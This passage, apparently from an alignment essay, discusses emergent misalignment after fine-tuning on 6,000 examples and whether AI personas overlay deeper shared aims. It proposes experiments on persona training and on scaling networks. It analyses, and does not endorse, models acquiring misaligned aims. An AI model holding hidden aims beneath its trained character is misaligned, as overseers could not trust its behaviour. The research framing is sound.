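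Emergent misalignment fits both readings. The model's behaviour changed all at once and in a recognisable direction, as we would expect if one character had replaced another. But the change took only 6,000 examples, which suggests that the original character wasn't deeply rooted. A better test would train copies of one network to play very different characters and look for aims they all shared. If those aims were stronger in larger networks, the pessimistic reading would be much more plausible.

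Even the optimistic reading is weak evidence about an enhanced person. A language model has nothing like the old brain circuits that, in Byrnes's model, steer human learning. Instead, engineers train each new model to behave like the Assistant, so no single character has grown from the level of GPT-4 to that of Claude Fable 5.2. The nearest human equivalent would be a series of increasingly able children, each taught good manners. To imitate the enhancement of one person, engineers could build a larger network around the connections of a smaller one that already had a persona, continue its general training without further character training, and repeat this several times. They could then ask the original model whether it approved of the result.
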